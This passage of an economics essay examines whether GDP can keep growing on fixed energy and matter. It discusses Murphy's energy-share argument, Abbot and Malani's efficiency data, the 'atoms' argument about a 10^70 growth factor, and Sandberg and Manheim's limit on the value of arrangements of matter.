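Murphy also argues that if GDP grows while the supply of energy stays fixed, energy must become an ever smaller share of spending. If the energy bill starts at 10 percent of GDP, his rough figure, and stays constant while GDP grows by 2 percent a year, its share falls to 1 percent after about 116 years and to 0.1 percent after about 233. Murphy doubts that something so essential could get that cheap, because somebody could then buy all of it. He expects the share to stop falling at some floor, perhaps 1 percent. After that, he thinks, any further rise in GDP would push up energy prices in proportion and would only be inflation.

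There may well be a floor, but growth wouldn't have to stop there. Suppose households buy only energy and virtual entertainment.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of energy | 1 | 1 |
| Price of energy | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| Units of entertainment | 99 | 100.98 |
| Price of entertainment | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total spending | $100 | $102 |
| Energy's share of spending | 1% | 1% |

The price of energy has risen as fast as total spending, so energy's share of that spending hasn't changed. But average prices have risen by only 0.02 percent, and real GDP has grown by 1.98 percent. Continued growth depends on whether producers can keep improving the entertainment without using more energy.

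A necessity can also be very cheap even though no one could buy all of it. Its price depends on what one more unit is worth, not on how badly people would suffer with none. Tap water takes a small share of spending in rich countries, but anyone who tried to buy all of it would drive up the price long before they succeeded.

Energy could get that cheap if people had nearly all the energy they wanted and new products needed hardly any more. But if each new virtual world needs another data centre, the companies building data centres will bid up the price of energy. The second case looks closer to the truth for now, since a dollar of AI computing seems to use somewhat more electricity than an average dollar of US GDP.

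Land is a partial precedent, because early economists such as Adam Smith expected it to limit growth. Abbot and Malani report that land use grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1960 and 2016, while economic output per unit of land rose by 3.85 percent a year, or about eightfold in total. But the world's use of energy, nitrogen and most metals grew quickly over roughly the same period. This is good evidence that other inputs can replace a scarce one, but weak evidence that an economy could grow with every input fixed.

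Abbot and Malani also calculate that output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and the population stayed the same, income per person could grow by 1.2 percent a year without using more energy. Murphy is less hopeful. He thinks efficiency may double only once more, since electric motors are already about 90 percent efficient and heating a litre of water will always take the same energy.

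These views are compatible, because output per unit of energy also rises when people switch to products that need less energy. Over 1,000 years, though, growth of 1.2 percent a year would mean about 150,000 times as much output from each unit of energy. If Murphy is right about machines, almost all of that increase would have to come from new and better products. Abbot and Malani's projections depend heavily on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With the parameter for this set at 0.9, the economy never reaches the heat limit, but at 1.1 it does so in less than 200 years.

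In his epilogue, Murphy concedes that life could perhaps keep improving for thousands of years on a fixed supply of energy, and that this would be a kind of growth. But he doubts that it could happen at 2 percent a year.

### What a growth factor of 10^70 means

Real GDP growth over long periods is calculated by comparing each year's output with the year before and multiplying the results. Growth of 2 percent a year for 8,200 years would multiply real GDP by 3 × 10^70, but no step in that calculation would compare the final year directly with today. The atoms argument instead treats the future economy as a stock of value that has to fit inside the galaxy.

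The atoms argument still works in two cases. If growth consisted of making more of the same product, such as bread, 3 × 10^70 times as many loaves would need more atoms than the galaxy has. And if everyone had the same homothetic tastes, people in the final year would find their goods as desirable as 3 × 10^70 times today's quantity of everything. It is hard to imagine any arrangement of a galaxy's atoms being that desirable.

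Without those tastes, real GDP can grow enormously even if the economy ends up with the same goods. Suppose an economy with the tastes in Trammell's example of food and string quartets follows economy A's path, which multiplies real GDP by 6.5, and then returns along economy B's path in reverse, which divides it by 5.2. It ends with exactly the goods it started with, but its real GDP is about 25 percent higher. If each round trip took 11 years, growth would average 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, real GDP would be up by a factor of roughly 10^70 without the economy using any more atoms.

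No real economy would behave like this, but a series of new products could have a similar effect. In the earlier example of apps, a new kind appears every ten years and GDP grows by 5 percent a year. After 10,000 years, real GDP would be 10^212 times as large, more than Hanson's 10^200. People would have 1,000 new kinds of app, and if each needed the same amount of hardware, running all of them would take 1,000 times as much as running one.

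Valuing today's output at old prices can also give absurd totals. In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post about automation and new goods, Jess Riedel notes that a transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949 and that the world now makes almost 10^21 a year. At the 1949 price, a year's worth of transistors, all of which fit on ordinary chips, would be worth about $10^24, or ten billion times the world's current annual output.

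Hanson's dice argument doesn't rule out a huge growth factor either. If there is a limit to how satisfied people can be, as in Trammell's example, they will refuse a one-in-10^69 chance of any prize, however large. Their refusal is evidence of a limit on satisfaction, but GDP can keep growing as satisfaction approaches that limit.

Karnofsky partly anticipates this objection. He says he means "really real growth", in which people get 2 percent more each year of whatever is valuable about the world's output. With that assumption, he makes a strong argument about how good life can get. But GDP doesn't measure that kind of growth, so the 2 percent in official statistics may not be the right rate to project.

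### How much better can atoms be arranged?

Even if the atoms argument sets no ceiling on GDP, an economy with a fixed amount of matter has to keep finding better ways to arrange it in order to keep growing. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, accept that people can organise matter into ever better forms, but argue that this must eventually end. By current physics, a limited region of space can hold only a finite number of distinguishable arrangements. If value depends on how matter is arranged, at least one arrangement is at least as valuable as every other, and after reaching it people can improve further only by getting more matter. Because they can't travel faster than light, the amount they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

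They also try to estimate the limit. If people instantly turned the whole galaxy into human beings, each of whom produced as much as the entire world does now, they calculate that the return on today's resources over 100,000 years would be only about 0.1 percent a year. This estimate is less convincing, because it assumes a maximum value for each person's output in today's dollars, and Caplan and Hanson disagreed about whether such a maximum exists.

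The argument from finite arrangements doesn't depend on that assumption, but it doesn't show when growth would have to end. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the number of possible states of the galaxy has about 3 × 10^133 digits. An economy that found one better arrangement every year for 8,200 years would have tried a negligible fraction of them. Most of the rest would be worthless, and nobody knows how many would be improvements or whether people could find them fast enough to keep GDP growing by 2 percent a year.
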